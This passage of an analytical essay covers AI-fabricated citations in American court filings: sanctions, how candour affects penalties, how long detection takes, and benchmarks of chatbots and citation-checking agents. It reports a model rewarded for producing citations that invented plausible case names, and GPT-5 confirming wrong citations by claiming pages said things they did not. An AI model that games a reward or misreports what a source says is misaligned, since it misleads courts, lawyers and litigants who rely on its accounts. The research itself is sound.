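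Some lawyers also blame other people or malware. In *Idehen v. Stoute-Phillip*, a New York landlord's lawyer said he had used Microsoft Copilot without reading the cases, then blamed malware and a hacker, then returned to his first account. The plaintiff's lawyers in *Montes* claimed that a law clerk had filed an earlier version by mistake. Barago quotes the court as calling their response "a blame game".

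A lawyer who gives a wrong explanation for false citations may be mistaken rather than lying. A Texas lawyer named Chang initially blamed a Westlaw research tool for his. He later said he had traced them to ChatGPT, which had altered real citations and added new ones when he used it to improve his writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*. If his later account is true, he had checked so little that he didn't know which program had caused the errors.

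Lawyers sometimes report themselves to a regulator, but that usually doesn't mean they found the error themselves. The three lawyers in *Billups*, the Mississippi case, reported themselves to the state bar over a memorandum with false citations. Their firm had adopted a new AI policy after learning of the problem. The associate who wrote the memorandum violated the policy, and it emerged that she had drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations. The court disqualified all three lawyers from the case and ordered the firm to audit its work.

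### Does candour reduce the penalty?

The legal analyst Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent, resolved American cases from Charlotin's database, all involving lawyers. A stricter sample included only cases with a meaningful connection to AI, a final judicial outcome and enough information to assess the lawyer's response. Serious consequences were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error, and much more common when they gave misleading explanations, shifted blame, repeated the misconduct or introduced new inaccuracies.

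Admitting the error may not have caused the lighter outcomes, because lawyers who did less wrong may also find it easier to admit it. In the Delaware case, a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers but none on their local counsel, who took responsibility. Law360 reports that he had also received the brief at the last minute, so the judge may have spared him for his candour, his smaller role or both.

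An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that minor errors lead to serious consequences 20% of the time and major errors 90% of the time, whether or not the lawyer admits the error promptly. Suppose also that 80% of the lawyers who admit promptly made minor errors, compared with 30% of the others. Serious consequences would then follow 34% of the prompt admissions and 69% of the other cases, so prompt admission would appear to halve the risk even though it had no effect.

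Adam Feldman also found that nearly every highly material error led to a serious consequence. Admitting such an error therefore can't have made a serious consequence much less likely, although it may have reduced the penalty. The association must come mainly from less material errors, or from a difference in the kinds of errors each group of lawyers made.

Some of the other findings concern additional offences more than candour. A lawyer who files more invented cases after a warning gives the court more to punish. Judges who impose a severe penalty also have to justify it, so they are likely to describe evasions in detail. Failla wrote that she had set out the history of *Flycatcher* at such length "to make a point". A judge who issues a small fine may not record an equally poor excuse.

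Better evidence comes from judges who give candour as a reason for a lighter penalty. internetcases, a legal blog, describes a court that fined a lawyer $1,000, below the usual $1,500 to $15,000, partly because he promptly admitted the error and withdrew the filing. But the court also found that he had either avoided checking his sources or ignored the other side's warning about fake quotations. A judge may therefore call an admission prompt if it comes soon after the court steps in, even if the lawyer ignored an earlier warning from the other side.

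ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees* reports that the large firm Gordon Rees voluntarily paid more than $55,000 of the other side's attorney fees in an Alabama bankruptcy case. The judge then reprimanded the lawyer who had taken responsibility, but declined to sanction the firm because of its efforts to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

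Remorse alone does not seem to guarantee leniency. Law360's *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit* reports that a Connecticut federal judge fined a remorseful lawyer $500 for one brief. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* describes another lawyer in the same state's federal court who filed two faulty motions, expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified citations. The judge still found subjective bad faith, and the lawyer had to pay $3,500. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes $10,500 in sanctions against a lawyer who admitted that he had not verified his work and against his firm, which vouched for his unblemished record.

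A poor attitude does not always lead to a heavy penalty. In *McCarthy v. DEA*, a lawyer filed misleading summaries and erroneous citations, and NYSBA described him as cavalier when caught. The Third Circuit only reprimanded him, because it had not yet cautioned lawyers about unverified AI research.

| Case | Lawyer's or firm's response | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Rees | Paid over $55,000 in fees voluntarily | No further sanction on the firm, reprimand for the lawyer |
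| Connecticut wage suit | Expressed remorse | $500 |
| Connecticut trademark suit | Expressed remorse, promised changes | $3,500 |
| *Idehen* | Blamed malware, then retracted | $1,000 and a disciplinary referral |
| *McCarthy* | Was cavalier | Reprimand |
| Oregon winery | Removed the false material and refiled | About $110,000, mostly fees |
| *Flycatcher* | Filed more false citations | Default judgment, nearly $39,000 in fees |

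The amounts are hard to compare because a fine punishes the lawyer, whereas fees repay the other side for its work. Gordon Rees responded far better than the lawyer in *Idehen* but paid 55 times as much. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon appeal, the lawyers asked to file an amended brief after the other side identified the hallucinations. The court allowed it on conditions but still made them pay fees because their opponents had already spent time on the original. Delay can increase the fees. *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors* (Sawicki, 2026) describes a $25,000 award in California that covered the work of answering an error-ridden motion and the motions that followed.

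Candour probably helps, but these cases cannot show how much. The lawyers who benefit most may never face a ruling, so a review of rulings could understate the value of admitting the error early.

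## How long after filing is a fabricated citation noticed?

The detection delay is the time from when a document is filed to the first recorded notice that a citation in it is false. It is easy to confuse with the time from that notice to the filing lawyer's admission, or with the time from filing to the court's decision.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal expenses, Vice Chancellor Will (2026) describes a brief filed on 22 January 2026 that contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The defendants pointed them out in their reply on 27 January, 5 days after the filing. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the brief and not verifying the citations. Will issued an order to show cause on 1 July, 160 days after the filing.

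Most of that wait had little to do with the false citations. Will ruled on the main dispute on 2 February but left the question of a penalty open. A magistrate decided a related motion in April before Will returned to the penalty.

### Why decision dates can't give the detection delay

Charlotin's database gives only decision dates, which show neither when someone filed a false citation nor when anyone first questioned it.

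Adding the filing dates would help only a little, because the time from filing to decision is only an upper limit on how long detection took. In *Flycatcher* and the Delaware dispute, detection took only a few days of that time. Some courts also rule much faster than others once they know about a problem. In *Kaur v. Desso*, a suit against federal officials, Judge Nardacci (2025) ruled 15 days after ordering a lawyer to explain fabricated quotations. A researcher who used decision dates would mostly be measuring how busy the judges were.

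### Fourteen cases with known dates

The table below shows a convenience sample of 14 cases, mostly well-known, for which court orders or detailed accounts give the filing date and a day by which someone had noticed a false citation. All are American and involve lawyers. Twelve come from federal courts, and 11 of the filings date from 2025. "By" marks the latest date on which someone could have first noticed the false citation, so the true delay in those rows may be shorter.

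| Case | Filed | First notice | Days to notice | First detector | Decision | Days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Apr 2025 | 0 | Court | 5 May 2025 | 21 |
| *Flycatcher* | 20 Jun 2025 | 22 Jun 2025 | 2 | Co-defendant | 5 Feb 2026 | 230 |
| *Leiske* | 22 Jan 2026 | 27 Jan 2026 | 5 | Opponent | 1 Jul 2026 | 160 |
| *Davis* | 31 Jul 2025 | By 6 Aug 2025 | 6 | Court | 2 Sep 2025 | 33 |
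| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | 9 Apr 2026 | By 16 Apr 2026 | 7 | Opponent | – | – |
| *Mata* | 1 Mar 2023 | 15 Mar 2023 | 14 | Opponent | 22 Jun 2023 | 113 |
| *Lifetime Well* | 4 Nov 2025 | By 18 Nov 2025 | 14 | Court | 26 Jan 2026 | 83 |
| *Jakes* | 5 May 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 22 | Opponent | 26 Jun 2025 | 52 |
| *Mattox* | 20 Jun 2025 | 29 Jul 2025 | 39 | Opponent | 22 Oct 2025 | 124 |
| *Coomer* | 25 Feb 2025 | By 21 Apr 2025 | 55 | Court, probably | 7 Jul 2025 | 132 |
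| *Couvrette* | 31 Jan 2025 | 4 Apr 2025 | 63 | Opponent | 12 Dec 2025 | 315 |
| *Jordan* | 17 Mar 2025 | 20 May 2025 | 64 | Opponent | 2025 | – |
| *Mavy* (Arizona) | 27 May 2025 | By 14 Aug 2025 | 79 | Court | 14 Aug 2025 | 79 |
| *Lexos* | 7 Jul 2025 | By 15 Dec 2025 | 161 | Unclear | 2 Feb 2026 | 210 |

The decision is the main ruling on the false citations, which is the order to show cause in *Leiske* and a magistrate judge's recommendation in *Davis*. Some courts set the amount of the penalty later. Vice Chancellor Will fined the lawyer in *Leiske* $2,500 and did not penalize his firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). The date for *Coomer* comes from Michigan Public (2025).

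If several filings contained false citations, the delay is counted from the filing whose false citation was noticed first. In *Jordan*, this gives a delay of 64 days. The housing authority had cited a different invented case earlier, on 6 February, and counting from that date would give 103 days.

The median delay is 18 days for all fourteen cases, 22 days for the seven that an opponent caught and 14 days for the five that a court caught. Fourteen cases are far too few to settle which group is faster, and reclassifying one of them reverses the order. The table follows Judge Kearney in crediting chambers with catching the fabrication in *Lifetime Well*, but the first recorded notice came from the opponent. Counting the case as the opponent's catch changes the medians to 18 days for opponents and 30.5 days for courts.

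In the 12 cases with an exact decision date, the median time from filing to decision is 118.5 days, but the median time from filing to detection is 18 days. Estimating the detection delay from a database's filing and decision dates would therefore give a figure more than six times too long.

### Does the calendar set the delay?

Court procedure suggests that opponents should notice a fabricated citation within weeks, because they have a deadline for answering. If the court is the first to check, months may pass before anyone in chambers opens the brief. An appeal court might take a year or more.

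The prediction works well for opponents. Six of the opponents' seven catches entered the record in briefs they were going to file anyway. The delays of 5 to 64 days therefore depend heavily on how much time the schedule gave each side, and they don't show that the lawyers in *Leiske* were more alert than those in *Jordan*. The exception is Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, where the opposing firm got in touch directly. Joel MacMull also wrote privately in *Flycatcher*, where his client had no need to answer the brief.

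An opponent with no brief to answer can take much longer to notice a fabricated citation. In *Jordan*, the opponent took 166 days to notice the invented case in the 6 February filing.

Courts fit the prediction less well. In three of the five cases where the court caught the fabrication, it did so within two weeks of filing. One was *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), an Indianapolis case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana. The defendants asked the court on 28 July 2025 to make the plaintiff hand over information. Her lawyer, Tae Sture, filed a response with two nonexistent citations at 11 pm on 31 July. The defendants replied on 4 August, and the court ruled quickly, on 6 August, because the period for gathering evidence on liability was about to end. Sture blamed the citations on his three-day deadline, and the magistrate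 judge answered that the court had spotted the problem in less time than Sture had been given to write the brief.

How soon a court notices a fabricated citation also seems to depend on the calendar, but the relevant date is when the judge needs the brief. That can be the same afternoon, as in *Lacey*, or many weeks later. In a Connecticut trademark case against a taco restaurant, a lawyer filed motions in April and May 2026. Law360's *Atty Faces Sanctions Over Fake Quotes In Taco TM Fight* (2026) reports that Judge Vernon Oliver identified 16 errors in them on 12 June, between 43 and 72 days after the first motion.

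*Lexos* may be a slower example. Lawyers for Lexos Media, which was suing Overstock.com over patents, filed a brief on 7 July 2025 to stop the court from excluding an expert witness. Judge Julie Robinson ordered them to explain the brief's nonexistent quotations and citations on 15 December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) later found that all five lawyers who signed the brief had broken Rule 11, and it penalized four of them. The December order doesn't by itself establish who first noticed the fabrications or when, so the 161 days between the brief and the order are only an upper limit on the time to detection, and *Lexos* counts towards neither median.

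The same caution applies to the Delaware federal order of November 2026, which concerned a brief filed in 2025. The magistrate judge ruled between 305 and 698 days after the filing, depending on the exact dates. Law360 credits the court with discovering the fabrication, but the court could have done so in the first week. The slow decision is therefore only weak evidence of slow detection.

### How slow are appeal courts?

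None of the 14 cases is an appeal, so the sample can't test the prediction that appeal courts take a year or more to notice a fabricated citation. The little evidence from elsewhere suggests that they can be faster.

In the *Whiting* appeals, the judges noticed the fabricated citations before the Sixth Circuit ruled on 13 March 2026. One of the two lawyers was still writing briefs in August 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026), so at least some of the briefing was less than eight months old at the time of the ruling.

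In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (2025), an Oregon appeal, Chief Judge Lagesen fined a lawyer $2,000 for citing fabricated cases in a brief and gave the lawyer's clients 28 days to file a new one. The court had evidently found the fabrications before deciding the appeal, as one would expect, since appeal judges usually have to read the briefs before they hear argument or rule.

A delay of a year or more seems more likely when the fabricated citation was first filed in the lower court and nobody there noticed it. Even if the appeal judges promptly check the papers they receive, the citation is already old by then.

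### From notice to admission

Eight of the 14 cases have a datable admission that the authorities were false or came from AI. The admission came on the same day as the first notice in *Coomer*, 1 day later in *Leiske*, 2 days later in the Sullivan & Cromwell matter, 14 in *Davis*, 17 in *Lifetime Well*, 44 in *Mattox*, 61 in *Flycatcher* and 71 in *Mata*.

Lawyers often admit nothing until the court steps in. In *Mata*, the judge issued an order to show cause after 50 of the 71 days had passed. In *Mattox* it was 30 of the 44 days, and in *Lifetime Well* 8 of the 17. The lead lawyer in *Lifetime Well*, Yen-Yi Anderson, had unusually good reason to act earlier. On the day the opponent flagged a false quotation in her motion, her staff discovered that the law clerk who had worked on the motion had used AI in two other cases. Anderson still filed a reply a week later without rechecking the motion.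 She later wrote that her firm "did not put the pieces together" until the court's order.

An early response can also fall short of an admission. In *Fuller v. Hyde School*, a Maine case described by the legal blogger Folsom, a lawyer answered the other side's complaint with a notice of errata and attributed the problems to AI only in a later filing, in March 2026. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* gave what the court called a "more accurate explanation" at a hearing on 26 June 2025. In a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2026), a man named Nwaubani cited a nonexistent Supreme Court decision, *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Jackson*. He first denied using AI and said he had meant to cite something else.

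The admission in *Leiske* came after one day, but it was incomplete. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks from invented statements of law but kept the statements. A day later, the lawyer insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the argument.

He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will disagreed, because the duty to confer exists to help parties settle disputes and she saw nothing to negotiate about false citations. That seems right, although a private warning can be the quickest way to get a false citation withdrawn. If lawyers had to discuss errors privately first, the first recorded notice would come later and some fabrications would never reach the docket.

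### What happens while nobody notices

Until someone complains, a lawyer may keep using the method that produced the fabricated citation. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case, this led to 11 faulty filings in 37 days.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Harrison Howie, used ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive. On 20 June 2025 he filed a response on summary judgment that cited six nonexistent cases. By 27 July he had filed ten more documents containing false material, including six requests about what evidence should be allowed at trial. One of the ten was a motion for sanctions against the defendants that cited two nonexistent cases.

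In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (E.D. Okla. 2025), the defendants reported on 29 July that they could not locate several cases in the June response. Howie's motion for sanctions may have given them an earlier chance to notice, since his 27 July reply in support of it suggests that they had already answered the motion. But the court mentions no earlier complaint from them.

Howie then asked to amend his papers to fix "clerical and formatting errors". The magistrate judge, Jason Robertson, instead reviewed everything the plaintiffs had filed in the case and found 28 false or misleading citations. Fourteen were to nonexistent cases, and the other 14 cited real authorities wrongly or misquoted them. The order names 12 nonexistent cases, two of which appeared in two filings each.

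Eight of the 14 citations to nonexistent cases came after the June response. If the defendants had complained about that response within ten days, and Howie had taken the complaint seriously, the court might never have seen those eight and would have had far less to review. Robertson had to cancel a hearing on the pending motions and hold two hearings on the false citations, the second because two of the plaintiffs' lawyers had missed the first.

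Earlier detection would probably have helped less in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes three briefs over five months, but the dates in Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) put only 91 days between the first and the last:

| Date in 2025 | Event | Nonexistent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Plaintiffs ask for summary judgment | 2 |
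| 4 April | Defendants identify both cases, and plaintiffs file their response the same day | 7 |
| 25 April | Plaintiffs file a notice of errata that leaves the passages unchanged | – |
| 2 May | Plaintiffs file their reply | 6 |

A warning in February might have prevented the seven fabricated cases in the April response. But the plaintiffs' side cited six more in its reply, 28 days after the defendants did warn it that AI might have hallucinated the first two. The reply also attributed fabricated quotations to seven real cases and to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law.

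Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $500 for each of the 15 nonexistent cases and $1,000 for each of the eight quotations, a total of $15,500. The reply accounts for $11,000 of that, or 71%. Its errors should have been the easiest to avoid, since the defendants had already told Brigandi's side what was wrong.

The two lawyers on the plaintiffs' side also had to pay $94,704.38 in fees for the defendants' legal work. Clarke dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good, partly because of evidence that the main plaintiff, Joanne Couvrette, had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. The plaintiffs had been seeking $12 million, ABA Journal reports, and have appealed. Brigandi said in July 2026 that he had never used AI.

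The detection delay therefore matters most when the filing lawyer would stop citing fabricated cases after a warning. Opponents can't know in advance whether the lawyer would stop, so they have good reason to complain as soon as they have checked the citations, even if their next brief isn't due for weeks.

### Two biases in the measured delay

Someone may notice a fabricated citation before the first recorded notice, which makes the measured delay too long. In *Flycatcher*, MacMull emailed the filing lawyer after two days but told the court after six, so the delay measured from the docket alone would be three times as long. The 14 days for *Lifetime Well* likewise run to the opponent's brief, although someone in chambers had noticed earlier.

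Lawyers who notice a fabricated citation but wait until their next brief to report it also make the delay in noticing look longer than it was. In cases where opponents found the fabrication, the median delay is 22 days, from *Jakes*. If Jakes's lawyers spotted the false material a week before they filed their response, which is quite possible when preparing a detailed brief, the true median would be 15 days.

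The second bias makes the typical delay look too short. A case can't enter the record until someone has noticed the false citation, so the recent filings in any collection are those where someone noticed quickly. A brief filed on 1 September 2026 could be in a collection made on 5 December only if someone noticed the false citation within 95 days. September filings whose false citations take longer to notice will appear next year or later.

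This matters more because the number of false citations has grown very fast, as Bloomberg Government's figures for 2025 show. If the number were steady, citations from earlier years that were caught late would fill the gap.

An invented example shows how badly this can distort a median. Suppose lawyers file 100 briefs with fabricated citations in the middle of 2024 and 700 in the middle of 2025. Readers notice 40% of them after 30 days and the other 60% after a year. A researcher collects all the known cases at the end of 2025.

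| Invented example | Noticed after 30 days | Noticed after a year | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 800 briefs | 320 | 480 | 365 days |
| Briefs known at the end of 2025 | 320 | 60 | 30 days |

The researcher would have all 320 quick catches but only the 60 slow ones from 2024, because nobody has yet noticed the 420 slow ones from 2025. The median delay would appear to be a month when it is actually a year. The problem is worse in a database like Charlotin's, because a case that someone has noticed may still wait months for the court decision it needs to qualify.

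The two biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. The first probably amounts to days or weeks in most cases, while the second can hide delays of a year or more. Neither includes the fabricated citations that nobody ever notices, since they have no delay to measure.

A researcher could avoid most of the second bias by studying only filings from 2023 and 2024, which readers have now had at least 23 months to question. Of the 14 cases in the table, only *Mata* is old enough to qualify.

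## Which false citations are easy to catch, and which get past readers?

Whether a reader notices a false citation, and how soon, also depends on what is false about it.

### Five kinds of error

The Princeton study *Who Checks the Citations?*, which Liu, Stammbach and Henderson published in June 2026, sorts false citations into five types:

| Type | Example | Work needed to expose it |
|---|---|---|
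| Nonexistent case | A self-represented litigant in Nevada cited *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974) | One lookup |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | One lookup, then comparing the names |
| Wrong page reference | A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68 | Reading the cited page in a copy that has page numbers |
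| Altered quotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on punishing bad-faith litigation, in words the decision does not contain | Searching the opinion's text |
| Misrepresented case | Blackburn's brief in *Jakes* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about identifying defamatory words, which the decision does not discuss | Reading the opinion |

Nonexistent cases and mismatched names are the two forms of fabricated citation. Liu and colleagues note that a database lookup can identify both, whereas finding the other errors requires access to the opinion. Searching by name as well as by volume and page helps distinguish fabrications from typos. When the researchers ran their software on briefs from before 2022, it found more than ten typos that the lawyers had missed. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and a reader who looked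 up only the volume and page could have thought the case was invented.

False quotations are easy to catch once someone opens the opinion and searches for the quoted words. If a lawyer removes only the quotation marks, as the one in *Leiske* did, the same passages become misrepresentations of the case, which a text search can't expose. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the *Leiske* lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

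Asking a chatbot to correct its own quotations can fail too. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who said a law clerk had caught invented quotations in a first draft. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

The five types leave out real cases that a later court has overturned. According to Hicks, catching those requires a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. The established citators require a subscription.

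### How often do chatbots invent citations?

The Princeton researchers tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, each of which had been the default in the free version. They gave every model the same 92 drafting prompts, reconstructed from real filings with false citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked on CourtListener and Westlaw. The researchers counted only nonexistent cases and mismatched names as errors, so the true error rates must be higher.

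Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, invented 1.23%, but GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. The table shows what these rates would mean for a brief with 20 citations if each had the same independent chance of being fabricated:

| Model | Invented citations | Chance that the brief contains at least one | Chance that a reader who checks three at random finds one |
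|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | 18% |

Fabricated citations probably cluster in the same briefs, because a filer with no genuine support for a weak argument is tempted to include several. Fewer briefs would then contain any than if the fabrications were spread evenly, but a spot check would still miss many of them.

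Most readers who check only a few citations presumably choose the ones that look odd. That worked better in 2023, when GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, so an unfamiliar name stood out. For GPT-4o models the median was as low as 105, and newer models also put more citations in each document. Readers now have more names to check and will not recognise many of the genuine ones, so unfamiliarity is a weaker warning than it was for the airline's lawyers in *Mata*.

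Invented names can also look familiar. *Better Call Reward* (2026) examined a model whose training rewarded it for producing citations. The model apparently invented *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the landmark case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. All 12 case names in one sample of its answers passed an automatic check of their form. According to the paper, partly correct names get past a casual reader, and only a database can separate them from real ones.

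GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the newest models may do much better. In the Thai law test *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 statute sections it cited from memory, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. The smaller GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Case citations are probably harder to recall than statute sections. Chen and colleagues found that the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 on recalling exact American case citations without searching.

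Tools that search real case law depend less on memory but still make errors. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real sources and, according to Demir, found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. As more drafters use such tools, a larger share of the remaining errors will presumably involve real cases, as in *Farris*. Thomson Reuters (2026), whose tool the lawyer in *Farris* used, says that a fabricated case is relatively easy to recognise once someone tries to verify it, and that a real case that does not support the claim is potentially more dangerous. The company has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the Princeton results also support the view that fabricated cases are easier to catch.

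### Can software check every citation?

To test this, the Princeton researchers built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts with known errors. One thousand are excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough that chatbots are unlikely to have written any of them. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 are descriptions of court holdings that language models had generated for an earlier study, and the researchers checked each one against Westlaw.

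They planted each type of error differently:

- For nonexistent cases, they combined random numbers with reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th".
- For mismatched names, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case.
- For wrong page references, they substituted another page of the same opinion.
- For altered quotations, a language model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
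- For misrepresented cases, a language model rewrote the description of the holding so that it became false.

Five models then worked as agents on 390 of the texts. They could look up citations on CourtListener, search the web, and open and search opinions, taking up to 30 steps per text. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and similar tools. Recall is the share of errors that a system found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

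| Measure | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 41.1% |
| Nonexistent cases | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched names | 100% | 83.8% | 100% | 49.1% |
| Altered quotations | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented cases | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| Wrong page references | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
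| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors without the search tools. With them, it used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt and ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, even though the median excerpt had two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are partly due to an easy test, since anyone who knows the reporters could reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th" without looking it up. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports a similar limitation in its own experiment, where a model told real citations from corrupted ones with 99.7% accuracy, largely from their surface form. Chatbots usually invent more plausible references, such as the one for *Varghese*, which leads to a real decision. That would count as a mismatched name in LePhantomCite, and GPT-5 found all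 of those too.

A bigger gap is that the researchers did not alter any citation missing from CourtListener, and most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models would catch invented Westlaw-only citations, which are common in real filings. The benchmark's false quotations are probably harder to catch than those in real filings, because chatbots often invent whole sentences instead of changing a word or two.

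### What does a false alarm cost?

For every 100 errors in the test, GPT-5 found about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code found about 63 and raised about 20. A law clerk who used GPT-5 instead of Claude Code would catch more errors but have to rule out nearly five more false alarms for each extra error caught.

A clerk can usually clear a false flag on a case's existence with one Westlaw search, but clearing a false flag on a holding requires reading the opinion, which is the work the software was meant to save. Whether GPT-5's extra catches justify that reading depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to check a citation unnecessarily. In a related experiment, Demir tries treating a missed error as 1, 5 and 10 times as bad as an unnecessary check, but knows of no measurement of the real ratio in legal research.

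The trade-off would be worse in ordinary briefs because they contain fewer errors. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite have one. If the rate of false alarms per genuine citation stayed the same, GPT-5 would raise about 16 false alarms in a flawless brief with 40 citations, and Claude Code would raise two or three. A clerk who kept getting 16 false alarms per brief would probably soon stop looking up the flagged cases, and a judge who trusted the flags could order an innocent lawyer to explain a genuine citation. No court appears to screen incoming filings this way yet, but these figures are a good reason to have a person check every flag before a court acts on it.

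### Genuine cases that free databases lack

Many of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener's free data. The test texts contained 132 genuine citations that returned no match there. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

The better systems looked for other evidence. GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, on CourtListener or Google Scholar, but it found a federal court document that cited it through a web search. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm that a case exists without confirming its Westlaw number. Every unmatched citation in this group was genuine, so a system that accepted all of them would have made no mistakes on this test, but it would also accept invented Westlaw numbers if a brief contained them.

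A person without Westlaw or Lexis can't assume that a citation missing from CourtListener is invented. CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs the researchers collected. Suppose GPT-5.1 writes a brief and invents 6.57% of its citations, and CourtListener lacks 10% of the genuine ones. Of every 100 citations, about 7 would be invented and 9 would be genuine but missing from CourtListener. A citation the reader couldn't find there would then be more likely to be genuine than invented.

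A missing citation to a printed reporter is much more suspicious than a missing Westlaw number, because most gaps involve Westlaw and Lexis numbers. In *Flycatcher*, Affable's lawyer complained to the court that Westlaw numbers are hard to check without a subscription. Practice Source agrees but notes that he could use Westlaw at a nearby law library during its opening hours.

This is less of a problem in Canada, where CanLII, a free database, covers all jurisdictions and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. *Who Checks the Citations?* quotes a Canadian tribunal that considered "a simple search on CanLII" enough to verify that a case exists. An American court can't fairly expect the same of a self-represented litigant.

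Gaps in a database can also distort research on chatbots. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* finds that the coverage of the reference data determines the hallucination rate a study reports. The Princeton researchers reduced this risk in their test of ChatGPT by checking Westlaw as well as CourtListener.

### Do newer models read the cases better?

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models in the Princeton benchmark. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs, then either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page number. Verma gave the models the text of the cited page, so they did not have to find it.

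The language models caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong pages in opinions and 82% in briefs, but it also wrongly flagged about 14% of valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest, about 4% to 5%, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages in opinions.

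Liu and colleagues at Princeton attribute the poor scores on page references to missing page numbers in the free databases, and about a fifth of the opinions their agents retrieved did lack page numbers or usable text. Verma's results suggest that this may be only part of the explanation. Verma's models were given the right page and still missed many errors, often accepting a page because it concerned the same dispute or area of law.

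In one of Verma's examples, a quotation about analysing statements in context is cited to a page about casino competition in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation, with an explanation that the page explicitly made the point. In about two thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed, GPT-5 generated an explanation that the page expressly stated something that was not there. A clerk who read only that explanation would have no reason to open the case.

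Verma then told the models to check for the quoted words and for support on the cited page. They caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. For exact quotations, an ordinary text search seems better than using a model.

Demir tested several newer but inexpensive models on a related task. The models had to choose which of five holdings a court had cited a case for, or answer that none was right. When the correct holding was missing, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong one 38% of the time, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so 86% of the time. There appear to be no published results on how well the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, check case citations.

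It makes the most sense for software to look up every citation and for a person to read the cases that matter to the ruling. According to Hicks, Free Law Project's tool for developers can already check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

### Why the record contains too many invented cases

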